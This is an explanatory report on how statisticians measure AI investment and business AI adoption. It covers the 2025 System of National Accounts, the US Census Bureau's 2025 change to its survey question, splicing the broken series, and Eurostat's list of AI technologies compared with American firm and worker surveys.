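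Part of the gap between cloud companies' spending and the official investment figures arises because companies report their capital spending for the whole world and include buildings, generators and other things besides computers, as a Federal Reserve (2017) note points out. Canada had the same puzzle as the United States, and *Weak ICT Investment in Canada and the United States* (2018) gives the same two explanations, efficient cloud services and uncounted equipment, for both countries.

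Two firms that use the same program in the same way can still have it recorded differently, one as a software asset and the other as a cloud service. A licence for more than a year is normally an asset, even if the program runs in a cloud provider's data centre, while pay-as-you-go access is a running cost. The treatment therefore seems to depend on how firms pay, which the task force wanted to avoid. In the rule's defence, a company can look up the length of a contract, whereas a statistician would often have to guess whether the company intends to keep renewing one.

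### AI and data in the 2025 system

The UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the System of National Accounts in March 2025. In *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, Strassner explains that the new edition treats AI as a type of computer software and asks countries to show it on a separate line within the software total. The accounts value an AI system at its market price if a company buys it as an asset, and at cost if the company builds it for its own use. Software already counted as investment, so the new line does not by itself change GDP. It would show how much of software investment is AI, once countries have worked out how to estimate that share. In late 2024, Strassner still listed experiments on this as a next step.

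The new treatment of data makes a larger difference. The previous edition counted a database as an asset but not the information in it, according to Singh (2025). The 2025 edition also counts the information if it is digital and brings an economic benefit when businesses use it in production. The Bennett School (2026) reports experimental estimates that this change raises measured GDP by 1.5 to 2 percent in the United States and Canada. Britain expects to make the change within about two years, and a similar effect there would add £40 billion to £50 billion to GDP.

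Countries are just starting to apply these rules. Canada has worked on its estimates of data since 2019 and presented them at a 2025 conference session on early implementation, while the American figures remain experimental. The estimates will depend heavily on what counts as data. The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* estimates that the public sector alone invested £47 billion to £48 billion in data that year, 16 percent of the national total. That implies a total of about £300 billion, at least six times the expected addition to GDP. Some of this spending is probably in GDP already, as software or public services, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the government also uses a much wider definition.

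The new SNA treats data and databases as a single asset, although they are different. The UN Statistics Division argues that separate estimates would be hard to compile because businesses usually produce or buy the two together. A more exact rule would be worse if only a few countries had the records to apply it, because the others would each improvise, as countries did with software in the 1990s. BEA (2013) also gave international comparability as a reason when it began to count research and development as investment. A shared rule can still misstate the level of investment, but it makes differences between countries easier to interpret.

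Much of what people call AI investment will not appear on the new AI line. Chips and data centres count as investment, but as equipment and buildings. A business that pays for an AI model by the amount it uses would answer yes to a survey about AI use, but its payments are a running cost under the rule for cloud services. Training staff to use AI doesn't create an asset in the accounts either. The OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a wider definition that includes skills and corporate training, along with research, data and equipment. It uses patents, university programmes and workforce statistics to estimate how much of each category relates to AI. The OECD's total is therefore more useful than the SNA's AI line for judging how much a country is spending to prepare for AI, but the two are unlikely to match.

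AI could also make the older estimates of own-account software less reliable. Suppose the insurance company uses AI to write the same programs with five programmers instead of ten. Under BEA's original method, its estimated investment falls from about $500,000 to about $250,000, because the allowance for other costs shrinks along with the pay. Estimated real investment also halves, because the original price index assumed that programmers never become more productive. BEA later allowed for some productivity growth by giving the price of packaged software a 25 percent weight in the index, but this fixed allowance would not respond to a sudden change in how companies write software.

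## The US Census Bureau's change of question in 2025

Surveys can measure AI use that investment figures leave out. The main official survey in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which collects data from firms every two weeks. From September 2023 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". On 17 November 2025 it began asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead, and the reported adoption rate rose from about 10 percent to 17.3 percent, nearly all of it because of the new question.

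### How the survey works

According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses every year. The sample covers employers in most sectors, with farming and government the main exceptions. The Bureau divides it into six panels and contacts one panel, about 200,000 businesses, every two weeks, so it contacts each business every 12 weeks. Answering is voluntary, and most questions about current conditions cover the previous two weeks.

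Unlike many Census Bureau surveys, the BTOS does not over-sample large firms (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, 2024). By Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees made up 2.2 percent of respondents in late 2025, or about 440 out of 20,000 in each round. Such firms employ 56 percent of workers. The employment-weighted rate depends heavily on the few that reply, so it is less precise than the firm-weighted rate, which they barely affect.

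About 16 percent of the businesses contacted replied in the winter of 2023–24, and only about 10 percent two years later. The Bureau compensates by giving more weight to the businesses that did reply:

final weight = sampling weight × A × B

Weight A makes the respondents in each state and size class also represent the businesses there that did not answer. If 8 of 100 small firms in Ohio reply, A is 12.5 for each of them. Weight B repeats the adjustment for each sector and size class. The largest of the three size classes starts at 20 employees, so it includes firms with 25 employees and firms with 25,000.

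This adjustment cannot correct for AI users being more likely to reply than similar firms that don't use AI. Suppose 20 percent of firms use AI, and 12.5 percent of users reply but only 9.4 percent of non-users. The overall response rate is then 10 percent, and the survey shows an adoption rate of 25 percent. Nobody knows whether the BTOS has this kind of bias, and the published standard errors would not reveal it. But it probably did not cause the jump in November 2025, because the Bureau did not change its sampling or weighting methods.

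### Where the old wording came from

The phrase "in producing goods or services" goes back to the Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey. *Measuring AI Use by U.S. Businesses* (Dinlersoz, 2024) describes how the Bureau asked in that survey about ten technologies, including machine learning and voice recognition, but did not mention AI by name. The Bureau named AI in the 2019 edition and kept the phrase about production to capture "significant" use.

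The case for such a filter was stronger by 2023, when anyone with a web browser could use a chatbot. A question about any use of AI would have counted a firm where one person had asked a chatbot to tidy up an email. Bonney and colleagues accepted that the BTOS rate might miss incidental uses and AI inside products that firms bought from others. They argued that it still captured the more direct and significant uses, which mattered most for judging whether AI was transforming the economy.

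Keeping the phrase also allowed a rough comparison with earlier years. The 2019 survey found that 3.2 percent of firms had used AI between 2016 and 2018, excluding those that answered "do not know". On the same basis, the BTOS rate for February 2024 was 6.0 percent. The older question had a much longer reference period, so growth was probably larger than these figures show.

But the phrase limits the question to certain parts of the business, and where a business uses AI is a poor guide to how much that use matters. A hospital that used AI to schedule all its nurses could reasonably have answered no, since scheduling is administration, while a bakery that had asked a chatbot for one new recipe could have answered yes.

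### What the interviews found

In 2025 the Census Bureau tested new AI questions by interviewing businesses about how they understood them. Its *Generic Information Collection Request* called for up to 30 interviews in two rounds, with priority for companies that had already reported using AI. Testing ended on 20 June, according to the Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025).

Some of the businesses did not think they produced anything, so a question about producing goods or services seemed not to apply to them. Others used AI in hiring, accounting or project management but answered no.

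The two findings reveal different problems. A consultancy that used AI to write reports for clients was using it to produce a service, so it was wrong to answer "no" to the old question, and such errors made the old rate too low even by its own definition. A factory that used AI only to screen job applicants was right to answer "no". Its answer misleads only readers who took the rate to mean the share of businesses that use AI in any way.

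A smaller edit could have corrected the misunderstanding without widening the concept. In the Census Bureau's *BTOS Core Questionnaire V4*, the question about the next six months refers to "producing goods or providing services", which a consultancy would find harder to misread. The November 2025 wording made both changes at once, so the jump in the series mixes their effects. The thirty interviews, mostly with AI users, cannot separate these effects either, because they can reveal problems with a question but not how common those problems are.

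### The series and its break

The early figures below come from Bonney and colleagues, and the September 2025 figure comes from Goldschlag. The rest come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

| Two weeks covered | Question | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| February 2024 | Producing goods or services | 5.4% |
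| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 10% |
| 3–16 November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| 6–19 April 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| 21 September–4 October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| 19 October–1 November 2026 | Any business function, with AI renamed "Super Intelligence" | 25.0% |

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. It dates each figure by when the Bureau collected the answers. These dates are two weeks later than those in the table, so the 19.8 percent appears there under 3 May.

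A federal government shutdown cancelled three survey rounds just before the change. The last round with the old question and the first with the new one therefore began eight weeks apart, and some businesses must have adopted AI in between. Allen calculates that the old rate had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025. At that pace, eight weeks would add 0.6 points, so the new wording would account for about 6.7 points of the 7.3-point increase.

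The adoption rate then took 46 weeks, until early October 2026, to rise by another 7.3 points. A chart joining the two series would show two increases of the same size, but only the second mostly reflects businesses adopting AI.

The break is larger for big firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) plots the rates by firm size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share that reported using AI rose from about 12 percent in September 2025 to about 30 percent by February 2026. Large firms have personnel, marketing and accounting departments in which somebody may be using AI, so the wider question gave them more ways to count as users. Under the old wording, the smallest firms had sometimes reported more use than medium-sized ones, and Allen notes that this pattern faded under the new wording.

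### Why one splice factor does not fit

Among the five industries that Allen compares, the jump ranged from 47 percent in professional services, such as law and consulting, to 159 percent in manufacturing. In percentage points, however, the jump was larger in professional services (10.6 points) than in manufacturing (7.5). The first two columns below show the rates implied by these figures, with a similar estimate for finance based on Allen's growth figures for that sector. The last two columns apply the national adjustment to each sector's old rate, first by multiplying it by 1.73 (17.3 / 10) and then by adding 7.3 points.

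| Sector | Old question | New question | Old rate × 1.73 | Old rate + 7.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% | 39.1% | 29.9% |
| Finance | 16.6% | About 30% | 28.7% | 23.9% |
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% | 8.1% | 12.0% |

Multiplying a sector's old rate by the national ratio of 1.73 gives roughly the new rate in finance, and adding the national increase to the old rate does so in manufacturing, but neither method is accurate for professional services. An analyst who used the ratio for every sector would see an apparent fall in professional services from 39 to 33 percent that autumn, as if many firms had stopped using AI.

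The difference probably arose because a law firm's main product is documents, so much of its AI use already counted as production, while a manufacturer's marketing and accounts are clearly separate from its production line. Manufacturers also know that they produce goods, so most of their jump probably came from the new question's wider scope and little from misunderstanding of the old one. Both could have contributed in professional services.

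Each sector therefore needs its own splice, and the result still depends on the method. Allen reports median growth of 76 percent among the five industries over the last year of the old series. If both sectors in the next table grew by that much, their rates under the old question a year earlier were 12.8 percent in professional services and 2.7 percent in manufacturing.

| Sector and splice | A year earlier | After the change | Growth |
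|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services, ratio (× 1.47) | 18.9% | 33.2% | 76% |
| Professional services, additive (+ 10.6) | 23.4% | 33.2% | 42% |
| Manufacturing, ratio (× 2.59) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 76% |
| Manufacturing, additive (+ 7.5) | 10.2% | 12.2% | 20% |

The ratio splice assumes that a year earlier manufacturers' use of AI outside production was also about 1.6 times their use in production. The additive splice assumes that 7.5 percent of manufacturers already used AI only outside production a year earlier, and that this share did not grow. Neither assumption is very plausible. Office chatbots were spreading quickly, so the additive splice probably understates growth. Use outside production may also have grown faster than use in production, in which case the ratio splice understates growth too.

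The choice of splice also affects how much AI adoption seems to have sped up. Since the break, the national rate has risen by about 8 percentage points a year. The old rate's last annual rise was 3.9 points. An additive splice leaves that figure unchanged, so the pace appears to have doubled. A ratio splice raises it to 6.7 points, so the pace appears to have increased by only about a quarter.

### What the supplements add

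The Bureau has twice added a longer set of AI questions to the BTOS. The first supplement ran from December 2023 to February 2024 and had 13 questions. In earlier tests, respondents most often had trouble deciding what counted as AI. The supplement therefore began with a list of 17 examples, from machine learning to virtual agents, and an "other" option. A manager who thinks the business has no AI may recognise its website's chatbot in such a list. European statistical offices also use such a list for their main AI figure.

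Bonney and colleagues found that marketing automation was among the most common applications businesses reported, even though the question still referred to AI used in producing goods or services. Marketing is not production for most businesses, so some respondents must have interpreted the phrase loosely.

The second supplement ran from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, and about 117,000 businesses replied. It replaced the mixed list of examples with separate questions about AI techniques and 15 business functions, and it asked whether workers used AI in their tasks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that among businesses using AI, 52 percent used it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common functions.

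That result is hard to reconcile with the old series. If IT came third with 41 percent, then at most 41 percent of the firms that used AI used it in production. Since 18 percent of firms used AI, that is at most about 7 percent of all firms. Yet a few months earlier, about 10 percent had answered yes to the old question, which asked about production. Some of them may have classified the same work differently on the new list. A consultancy, for example, might have put its client reports under strategy. Others had probably been answering yes because they used AI in marketing. The old question seems to have missed some firms that used AI in production and counted others that did not.

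The new question still leaves out some AI use. According to the summary of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. At least 5 percent of firms therefore had workers using AI but reported no use in a business function. Weighting by employment raises the two rates to 41 and 32 percent. Among firms using generative AI, 85 percent mentioned writing or editing, the most common task. The Bureau gives drafting emails as an example of a simple task that the old wording was not meant to cover.

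Comparing the two supplements is risky because the group of AI users changed between them. Dinlersoz reports that in early 2024 about a quarter of AI-using businesses used it to replace workers' tasks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in the second supplement 10 percent of AI-using businesses said AI performed a task an employee used to do. Yet the share of all firms replacing tasks rose from about 1.3 percent (a quarter of the 5 percent that used AI) to 1.8 percent (a tenth of the 18 percent that used AI). The share among AI users fell because the wider question had added many light users to the denominator. The Bureau also revised the question about tasks, so even this comparison is approximate.

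The share of AI users that said AI had reduced their employment fell from 2.6 to 2.0 percent between the supplements, but these firms rose from about 0.13 to 0.36 percent of all firms. Tabarrok's main conclusion still holds, because about 95 percent of AI users reported no change in employment in both supplements.

### An undercount or a narrower measure?

Other sources report much higher rates of AI use than the old BTOS figure. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms used AI, based on a survey of executives in four countries. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, when the BTOS rate was about 24 percent even with the wider question. These sources cover different populations of firms, so the gaps are weak evidence of an error in the BTOS.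 The interviews are better evidence because they show that some businesses gave the wrong answer and that others used AI in ways most people would expect an adoption rate to include.

Goldschlag, by contrast, argues that it is misleading to group a business that needs AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated its customer service. The narrow question was meant to count the first kind. This distinction matters to economists studying whether AI raises output. The narrow series also had a longer history.

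The old series also ended soon after it showed an apparent decline in AI use among large firms. In September 2025 the asset manager Apollo published a chart, which Willison reproduces, showing a fall from about 14 percent in July to 12 percent in August. Under the new wording, large firms' use rose steadily to about 41 percent by October 2026. The dip may have been noise, or large firms may have been dropping AI from production while adopting it in their offices. Only more data from the old question could have settled this.

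The wider question is the better choice for a headline rate because it is closer to what readers assume the rate measures. The narrow question did not reliably identify significant use, because some respondents interpreted it loosely. The number of business functions in which a firm uses AI would be a more direct test. In the second supplement, 57 percent of AI users used it in three or fewer functions, so about 8 percent of all firms used it in four or more. Asking that question regularly would measure substantial use without relying on the word "producing", but the Bureau has run the supplement only twice, about two years apart.

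### Asking both questions at once

The Bureau could have measured the effect of the new wording by giving each version to a random half of one panel. With 10,000 replies to each, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 10,000 + 0.173 × 0.827 / 10,000) = 0.005

The standard error for a single two-week round would have been half a percentage point, or somewhat more with survey weights, so one round would have been enough to measure a national jump of about 7 points. Running the experiment for a full 12-week cycle would have reduced the standard error to about 0.2 points and provided separate estimates for the larger sectors. A third version with the words "providing services" would have shown how much of the jump came from firms that had misunderstood the question.

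A longer overlap between the old and new questions would also have helped in deciding how to join the two series, by showing whether the gap between the two rates grew with the old rate or stayed at 7 points. Data from 2025 and 2026 could not prove what the gap was in 2023, but they would have been a better basis for estimating it than an assumption. After the overlap, the Bureau could have kept the old question in one of the six panels, which would have continued the narrow series every 12 weeks with a standard error of about 0.2 points.

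Matching firms that answered both the old and new questions gives a rough estimate of how much the change raised reported AI use. The sample that started in July 2025 completed one full cycle of six panels before the shutdown, so the Bureau had asked every business in it the old question once. It asked the same businesses the new question between November and February. The firms that switched from no to yes indicate the size of the jump, but some of them will have adopted AI in the meantime. The matched firms also may not be typical, since nine in ten businesses don't reply in a given round.

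The Bureau changed the question again less than a year later. An executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" from 19 October 2026, with a note that this was formerly called AI. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order left legal definitions of AI unchanged. The Bureau also replaced its examples of technologies, such as machine learning, with examples that are mostly uses, such as marketing and coding.

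After the question changed, the rate went from 24.6 percent to 24.2 and then 25.0. It had been rising by about 0.4 points per round since June, so the two new figures are 0.8 and 0.4 points below the trend, which is a small enough shortfall to be chance. The small net change could also be the result of two larger, opposing changes. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that "do not know" answers increased after the change, while the more familiar examples may have prompted other businesses to say yes. Any confusion could affect the employment-weighted rate more than the unweighted rate, because the firms that answered "do not know" in 2023–24 had 49 employees on average, compared with 34 for AI users and 19 for non-users.

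## The European list of AI technologies and the transatlantic ranking

The Census Bureau lets managers decide what counts as AI, while European statistical offices show firms a list of AI technologies and count a firm as a user if it ticks any of them. In early 2025 the European survey put AI adoption at 20 percent of firms in the European Union, while the BTOS put it at 7 percent in the United States. Yet American workers were more likely than European workers to use AI in their jobs. Differences between the two firm surveys explain part of this contradiction, but economists who tried to correct for them predicted an American rate twice the one the Census Bureau later found.

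### How the list works

Eurostat coordinates the annual survey, and national statistical offices collect the answers. In 2025 they surveyed 157,000 of the roughly 1.53 million EU enterprises with at least ten workers, counting employees and the self-employed (Eurostat, 2025). The survey leaves out farming, mining, finance and public services. The AI rate counts each enterprise equally, and 83 percent of the enterprises have fewer than 50 workers, so it mostly reflects small companies. The AI questions concern current use and have no fixed reference period, whereas the BTOS uses a two-week period.

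The table shows the 2026 list from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (European Commission, 2025). The German rates come from *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI adoption in Europe and the United States.

| AI technology | German firms using it, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Analysing written language, such as text mining | 14% |
| Generating pictures, video or sound | 14% |
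| Converting speech into machine-readable form | 11% |
| Generating written or spoken language, or program code | 9% |
| Identifying objects or people in images or video | 7% |
| Machine learning for data analysis | 6% |
| Automating workflows or assisting in decisions | 4% |
| Moving machines through autonomous decisions | 2% |
| Any of the eight | 26% |

The eight rates add up to 67 percent, so the average German firm that used AI ticked between two and three items, but the headline rate counts each firm only once.

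Like the examples in the first BTOS supplement, a list can remind managers of AI they would otherwise overlook. But it misses any technology not on it, and some items are vague enough to cause mistakes. For example, managers could count ordinary software as AI because plenty of it "assists in decisions". ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a conference presentation, identifies distinguishing AI from other algorithms as one of the difficulties of measuring AI use.

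Other European surveys define the category more broadly. A Eurobarometer survey asked small and medium-sized companies about "AI and algorithmic management", which includes digital scheduling and staff-monitoring systems that only sometimes use AI. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 42 percent said they used such tools, a figure that can't be compared with Eurostat's.

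### The series and the eighth item

Eurostat first asked about AI in this way in 2021 and has asked every year since except 2022. The list had seven items until 2025, when Eurostat added the generation of pictures, video and sound. The rates below are from The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025).

| Year | Items on the list | EU firms using AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 7.7% | – |
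| 2023 | 7 | 8.1% | +0.4 over two years |
| 2024 | 7 | 13.5% | +5.4 |
| 2025 | 8 | 20.0% | +6.5 |

Eurostat aims to publish each year's results in December, and the 2025 rate is the latest for the whole EU. Some countries have already published their 2026 results. The German rate rose from 26 to 37 percent, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The Finnish rate rose by 17 percentage points to 55 percent, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

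The new item probably explains only part of the rise in 2025. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports that 9.5 percent of EU firms ticked it, enough in principle to account for the whole 6.5-point increase. But most of those firms probably ticked something else as well, and so would have counted as users under the old list too.

A firm that ticked only the new item was still a real new adopter if it started using AI image or sound tools between early 2024 and early 2025, when, as Bick and colleagues point out, those tools improved greatly. The old list would have missed such a firm. The increase is false only to the extent that it counts firms that already used these tools in early 2024 and used nothing else on the list. Only 5.4 percent of EU firms used AI to generate language at that time, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*,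 a reprint of Eurostat's results. The share that generated only pictures, video or sound was probably no more than 1 or 2 percent.

An error of that size could change whether adoption appears to have sped up. If 1.5 percent of firms fell into this group, the 2024 rate on the eight-item list would have been 15 percent instead of 13.5. The rise in 2025 would then have been 5 points, slightly less than the previous year's rise.

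The new item can't explain the increases in 2024 and 2026, because the number of items stayed the same in both years. But Eurostat may have widened one of the older items. The reprint of the 2024 results describes it as generating written or spoken language, while the later list also includes program code. Firms that used AI only to write code must have been rare, so this probably made little difference to the headline rate.

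The list could have a larger effect on comparisons between countries. In Germany, the new item tied as the most common technology. In Ireland, it was not among the three most common, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a release from the Central Statistics Office (CSO). Adding it may therefore have raised some countries' rates more than others'.

### Firms that learn to recognise AI

Managers may also have become better at recognising AI that their firms already used. For this to explain the entire rise from 8.1 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025, managers at about 60 percent of AI-using firms would have had to overlook it in 2023, and none in 2025. That is hard to believe, since chatbots became ordinary office tools in those two years.

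A smaller effect is more plausible, and it could still distort the growth rate. If the survey caught 70 percent of users in 2023 and 85 percent in 2025, true adoption roughly doubled, from 11.6 to 23.5 percent, whereas the published figures show it growing by a factor of about two and a half.

The results for individual items are consistent with a mixture of real growth and changing interpretation. The share of EU firms that used AI to analyse written language rose from 2.9 to 6.9 percent between 2023 and 2024. A manager whose staff paste reports into a chatbot for a summary could reasonably tick that item. Some firms that already had text-mining software, which is a much older technology than chatbots, may also have ticked it for the first time because chatbots had led them to think of that software as AI.

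Worker surveys provide a partial check on the firm figures. Bick and colleagues surveyed workers in May and June 2025 and again in January and February 2026. The share of German workers who used generative AI for their jobs rose by no more than 1.1 percentage points between the two surveys. Even allowing for a couple of points of sampling error, that is much less than the 11-point rise among German firms between the 2025 and 2026 firm surveys.

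Both results could be right. A company with 30 employees becomes an adopter when one of them starts using AI. Small companies make up most of the firms in the survey but employ a much smaller share of workers, so the firm-weighted rate could rise quickly while the share of workers using AI barely changed. Or managers may have noticed that their staff were already using AI. In either case, the German figures are better evidence that AI reached more firms than that many more Germans were working with it.

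### Workers and firms in the opposite order

The American lead among workers is fairly well established because Bick and colleagues asked the same question in every country: "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In early 2026, 43 percent of American workers said yes, compared with an average of 32 percent in six European countries. The European rates ranged from 26 percent in Italy to 36 percent in Britain. Americans used AI for 5.2 percent of all working hours, roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy.

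The firm surveys gave the opposite ranking, with 20 percent in the EU and 7 percent in the United States in early 2025. Changing the American question in November 2025 did not reverse that ranking. The BTOS rate was 19.8 percent in April 2026, when Germany's rate was 37 percent and Finland's was 55 percent.

Bick and colleagues attribute the reversal to a difference in what the surveys counted. The old BTOS question covered only production, while the European list covers use for any purpose. But the European survey has follow-up questions about what firms use AI for. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), a shorter account by the same economists, reports that 35 percent of AI-using firms in the EU used it in marketing and sales, 31 percent in organising business processes, and about 21 percent in production. About 4 percent of all EU firms therefore used AI in production,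 compared with 7 percent of American firms. On this measure, the United States led every European country with data except Sweden and Austria.

This comparison is closer than the original, but the two questions still differ. The American figure includes finance, where AI use is high. It also includes firms with fewer than ten employees, although excluding them only lowers it to 6.3 percent.

A more serious difference is that European firms choose from seven business functions, each with its own examples. The examples for production are mostly industrial, such as predictive maintenance and assembly robots. Customer-service chatbots appear under marketing, and drafting documents under administration. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI might therefore choose administration in Europe, but in the United States it could have said that it used AI to produce a service. Some American firms also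 answered yes to the old question because they used AI in marketing. The American lead in production may therefore be smaller than 7 to 4.

### The prediction of 34 percent

Across European countries, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production, and the two rates are closely correlated, at 0.86. Bick and colleagues used this relationship to estimate what the European survey would have found in the United States. They predicted from the American production rate of 7 percent that 34 percent of American firms used AI for some purpose, about the same share as in the Netherlands.

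The first result from the Census Bureau's wider question, in November 2025, was 17.3 percent, about half the predicted rate.

The prediction did even worse than this suggests, because the 34 percent was for early 2025. By October the American production rate had reached 10 percent, which would predict 45.4 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's article. Based on the European relationship, including every purpose should have raised the American rate by about 35 points, but the new question raised it by about 7. The October prediction requires some extrapolation, because no European country had a production rate above Sweden's 9 percent.

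The failed prediction does not refute what Bick and colleagues said about the old question, which left out much of what the European survey counts. The rate jumped as soon as the Census Bureau widened the question. But the article's conclusion that the gap in AI use between American workers and firms was "mostly illusory" relies on the predicted rate. At 17 percent, the firm rate was still far below the 43 percent of workers who used AI.

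### Firm size and list prompts

One possible explanation for the gap is that the BTOS includes firms with fewer than ten employees. When Bick and colleagues excluded these firms, the prediction for early 2025 fell from 34 to 30 percent, and the November rate rose from 17.3 to 19.4 percent. Together these adjustments, which they describe as modest, reduce the gap from 17 points to 11. If the October prediction fell by the same proportion, it would be about 40 percent, leaving a gap of 21 points.

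Bick and colleagues put more weight on the difference between asking one general question and listing technologies. They cite the first BTOS supplement, which asked about specific AI technologies in early 2024. In that supplement, 8.8 percent of firms reported using AI to produce goods or services, compared with 5.0 percent on the standard question at the same time.

The supplement also covered six months instead of two weeks, so the list alone may not explain the difference. This matters less for a comparison with Europe, because the European question has no two-week limit either, and a firm that uses AI once a month could count itself as a current user. The supplement and the European survey therefore both differ from the standard BTOS question by listing technologies and by not limiting use to a two-week period.

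How much of the gap this effect closes depends on whether a list multiplies the adoption rate or adds a fixed number of percentage points to it. The same choice arises in a splice. The next table applies both methods to American firms with at least ten employees in the autumn of 2025.

| Method | Firms using AI for any purpose |
|---|---|
| New BTOS question | 19.4% |
| Adding 3.8 points for the list | 23.2% |
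| Multiplying by 1.76 for the list | 34.1% |
| Prediction from the European relationship | About 40% |

Multiplying closes about 70 percent of the gap, while adding closes less than 20 percent. Both calculations also assume that prompts still had the same effect almost two years later. The effect may have shrunk as managers became more familiar with AI, or grown as AI spread into more products that managers would not think of without a prompt.

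The St. Louis Fed's article also cites the second BTOS supplement as evidence that more detailed questions yield higher estimates of AI use. This evidence is weaker, because the supplement's rate for use in a business function was 18 percent, hardly above the rate from the general question, and its higher figure of 23 percent measured use in workers' tasks. Naming technologies may help managers remember using AI more than naming departments does, but the two supplements differ in too many other ways to show this.

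Randomly assigning businesses in a BTOS panel to either the general question or the European list would give a much better answer. Bick and colleagues describe a randomised experiment from August 2025 in which some American workers were first asked whether they had heard of generative AI, while others went straight to the question about using it. The first group reported less use, possibly because some people guessed that saying they had never heard of it would spare them further questions. A single extra question can therefore change the reported rate, but this experiment did not test lists.

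### Which firms are ahead?

The prediction could also have failed because the European ratio of five to one doesn't apply to the old American question. If only 60 percent of the American firms that answered yes would have chosen production on the European form, the American production rate in early 2025 would have been 4.2 percent, about the same as the EU's. At the European ratio, roughly 20 percent of American firms would then have used AI for any purpose, close to the share measured with the new question later that year. The 60 percent is invented, but the example shows that the result could be low even if managers didn't forget about AI. American firms may have been closer to the European average than the prediction implied.

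The worker surveys suggest that the BTOS still misses some AI use. Worker adoption rates exceed firm adoption rates by about 4 percentage points on average in Europe, but by about 26 in the United States. If the European pattern held in the United States, the American firm rate would be near 40 percent.

However, the pattern may not hold, because AI use in the United States is more common in larger workplaces. There, 53 percent of workers in establishments with more than 250 employees use AI, compared with 26 percent in those with fewer than ten. Bick and colleagues find that the American lead appears only in firms with more than ten employees, and that use rises less steeply with firm size in Germany, France and Italy. A rate that counts every firm equally gives little weight to the large employers where Americans are furthest ahead. The United States could therefore have a clear lead in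 the share of workers using AI but little or no lead in the share of firms.

The best comparison of firms comes from a survey in which research teams asked senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026 (Davis et al.). Yotzov and colleagues report that 78 percent of American firms and 65 percent of German firms used AI. These rates are weighted by employment, so they support an American lead among the firms where most people work, but they don't settle the ranking when every firm counts equally.

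The German results also show that two surveys can use similar lists and still disagree. The executives chose from a list similar to Eurostat's, yet their adoption rate of 65 percent was far above the official German rate, even the 37 percent for 2026. The largest difference was in text generation, which 46 percent of firms used according to the executives and 9 percent according to the official survey in 2025. Weighting and the executive survey's later date explain some of the gap. Bick and colleagues also suspect that asking executives about their own AI use first may have led some of them to report personal use as the firm's.

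European data on production use will be less complete for 2026, because the European Commission made the questions about purpose optional that year. The Commission's *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2026/1566* (2026), the regulation for the 2027 survey, makes those questions mandatory and keeps the same eight technologies. Economists can then check whether European firms still use AI for any purpose about five times as often as they use it in production.

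## Counting AI use through workers, executives and company records

Estimates of AI use in the United States differ widely across three surveys Allen compares. The BTOS put the rate among firms at 18 percent at the end of 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, found that 41 percent of workers used generative AI. Executives' answers to the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs, put the share of the workforce whose employer used AI at 78 percent. Surveys already disagreed in mid-2024, when work-related adoption rates ranged from about 5 to 40 percent across 16 surveys in a review Allen cites.

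Allen recommends the BTOS for the share of businesses that use AI, the RPS for the share of workers who use generative AI, and the SBU as an upper bound on workers' access to AI tools. If the BTOS and the SBU are both accurate, weighting the BTOS by employment should bring its estimate close to the SBU's 78 percent.

### How much weighting explains

Allen thinks the biggest source of variation is probably the difference in samples and units of observation. The table shows how much firm size matters. The rates for the two largest size classes are Census Bureau figures for spring 2026. The 18 percent for the smallest class is close to the national rate, which mostly reflects small firms. The 28 percent is an assumption.

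| Employees | Firms using AI | Share of all firms | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 18% | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50–99 | 28% (assumed) | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100–249 | 32% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 37% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

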